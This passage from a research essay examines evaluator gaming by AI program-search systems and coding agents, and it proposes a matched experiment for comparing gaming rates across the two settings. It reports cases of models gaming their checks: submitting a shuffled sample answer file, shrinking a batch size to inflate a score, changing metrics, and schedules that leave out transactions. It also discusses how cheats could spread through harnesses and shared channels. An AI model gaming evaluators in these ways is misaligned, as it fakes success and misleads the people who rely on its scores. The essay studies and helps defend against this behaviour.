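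An experiment on a GPU kernel separated the effects of training and search. Each version of the method had the same number of attempts:

| Does the model train? | Does the search reuse earlier programs? | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| Yes, for average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Yes, with the weights above | No | 5,274 |
| No | Yes | 2,061 |
| Yes, with the weights above | Yes | 1,203 |

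Reusing earlier programs with a frozen model cut the time by more than half, while training without reuse barely helped. These results come from single runs on one problem and measure speed, not gaming. Still, they suggest that a frozen system can put a lot of pressure on an evaluator, and training adds to this mainly when the search also builds on earlier programs.

*ThetaEvolve* describes safeguards against gaming, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* relies on validity checks and expert reviews. Neither paper reports a count of exploits that could be compared with the count from a search that uses a frozen model.

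*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train models for machine-learning engineering, does report gaming. On difficult tasks, the reward quickly levelled off at a very low value. The researchers found that the models, especially the smaller ones in early experiments, were randomly shuffling the sample answer file and submitting it as a solution. They added a language model to check the code before it ran, and flagged submissions received a reward of −0.5.

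Program search keeps only high-scoring programs, so any legitimate program that did better would soon have displaced a shuffled answer file, which scores poorly. Reinforcement learning, however, can favour low-scoring tricks, because a small but reliable reward can be worth more on average than legitimate attempts that mostly fail. A list of exploits from systems with frozen models may therefore miss some of what agents learn in training.

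HarnessTTT trains one model to write the harness that a second, frozen model uses to search for solutions, so part of what the system learns is in readable text. Ma and colleagues gave harnesses from a small model's searches to five other models, and their average scores on 11 tasks rose by 1.2 to 13.4 points. These figures are rough because there was only one search per model.

If a harness can pass on a search method, it could also pass on an exploit, much as a record of accepted cheats did in Vaid's experiments. It can also pass on warnings, as when the trained model, in a search on a problem about overlapping functions, wrote a tool whose description warned against a misleading calculation in the starting program.

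Ma and colleagues report their totals with and without two of their 14 tasks. One is a transaction-scheduling problem, a kind of task in which Oved and colleagues found winning solutions that left out transactions. The other is LLM-SQL, on which HarnessTTT scored 0.968, compared with a previous best of 0.799. That gain could be a real improvement or an exploit, and, as Ma and colleagues point out, evaluator scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

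### General agents that do discovery work

The line between discovery systems and general agents is also blurring because general agents are taking on discovery work. Vesper puts coding agents with file and tool access inside an evolutionary search. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that gaming becomes a particularly acute risk when agents can inspect and modify the evaluator.

*RecEvolve* (2026) describes an autonomous agent that improves recommender systems. In one session, the agent raised its score by reducing the batch size, the number of examples the model processes together, from about 8,000 to about 1,000. The model had to pick the right item for each user from the items in the batch, so the smaller batch made the task easier without improving the model's recommendations. A person noticed and reversed the change.

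The agent used a loophole, because the batch size was an ordinary setting that it could change. This closely resembles The AI Scientist's tendency to change a metric and then compare the new number with the old baseline. The agent was doing the same kind of work as a discovery system and gamed it in a similar way, so the comparison between the two is hardly an analogy here.

OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 combines features of discovery systems and general agents more fully. Teams of agents produced results including the proof that fluid equations with an outside force can break down. Agents of this kind can choose their own methods and divide up the work, as general agents do. But when a result includes a formal proof, Lean checks it at least as exactly as any evaluator in FunSearch would.

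That check protects the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it doesn't control how the agents behave along the way. A channel that agents use to share useful intermediate results, like the message board in the July incident, could also spread a cheat. FunSearch's candidates are short functions that can't communicate with each other, so evidence from it has little bearing on this risk.

### A matched test

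To find out whether rates carry over, researchers could test the same models in program search and in agent tasks, and see whether the models that game most in one setting also game most in the other. Existing results can't simply be lined up, because the studies used different models, prompts and evaluators. A fair test would need the following:

1. **The same problems and evaluators.** Each evaluator would have a known flaw, and each problem would also have an honest solution.
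2. **Two settings.** In program search, the model would get earlier programs with their scores and reply with an edit. In the agent setting, it would get the problem in a folder and use tools to solve it.
3. **Matched instructions.** Both settings would describe the goal in the same words and give the same access to the evaluator's code. Half of the runs in each setting would add an explicit rule against exploiting the evaluator.
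4. **The same definition of gaming.** Reviewers would classify the programs without information about which setting they came from. In program search, they would count only the first exploit in each lineage.

Comparisons between general agents and discovery systems also need to match the amount of computing used. An agent may read files and run tests for an hour before it submits anything, while a search candidate can be a single model reply. Researchers could report exploits both per attempt and per million tokens, since the two measures may rank the systems differently.

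Having five models limits how clear the answer can be. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways. If the two settings were unrelated, the rankings would match exactly or differ by one swap of adjacent models in 5 of those 120 cases, so agreement that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

Each rate must also be measured over enough attempts. If one model games the evaluator in 1% of attempts and another in 2%, 1,000 attempts each would yield about 10 and 20 exploits, a difference that could plausibly be chance. With 5,000 attempts each, the expected counts of 50 and 100 would leave little doubt about which model has the higher rate. That many agent runs would be expensive, so it would make sense to choose problems on which models game the evaluator more often.

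If the rankings agreed both with and without the added rule, program search could be an inexpensive first test of a new model. If they agreed only without the rule, the test would measure how models pursue a score, but not whether they follow a rule. If they didn't agree in either case, discovery systems could still provide examples of exploits, but they would be a poor basis for predicting which agents are likely to cheat.

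Researchers could use the same set-up to test remedies. They could repair each evaluator using only the exploits that program search had found, then measure how much gaming by agents fell. They could also do the reverse, using the agents' exploits to make the repairs and measuring how much gaming by program search fell.

Several studies cover parts of this test. Liu and colleagues' comparison of search methods separates the effect of the method from that of the model, but it used only one model, so it can't rank models. Its tasks also involved written rules instead of programs. Vaid tested several models but didn't run a program search.

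Sakana AI used KernelBench for evolutionary search, and Zhang and colleagues used it with single prompts. The two studies also used different models and evaluators, so a difference in gaming between them could have several causes.

Ma and colleagues' transfer experiment already has much of the structure this test needs. They ran five models through the same search, with the same settings and two different harnesses, and recorded how often each model used the new tools. Adding evaluators with known flaws and counting exploits would provide the program-search half of the test. For the agent half, the same five models would have to work on those problems in an ordinary coding environment.
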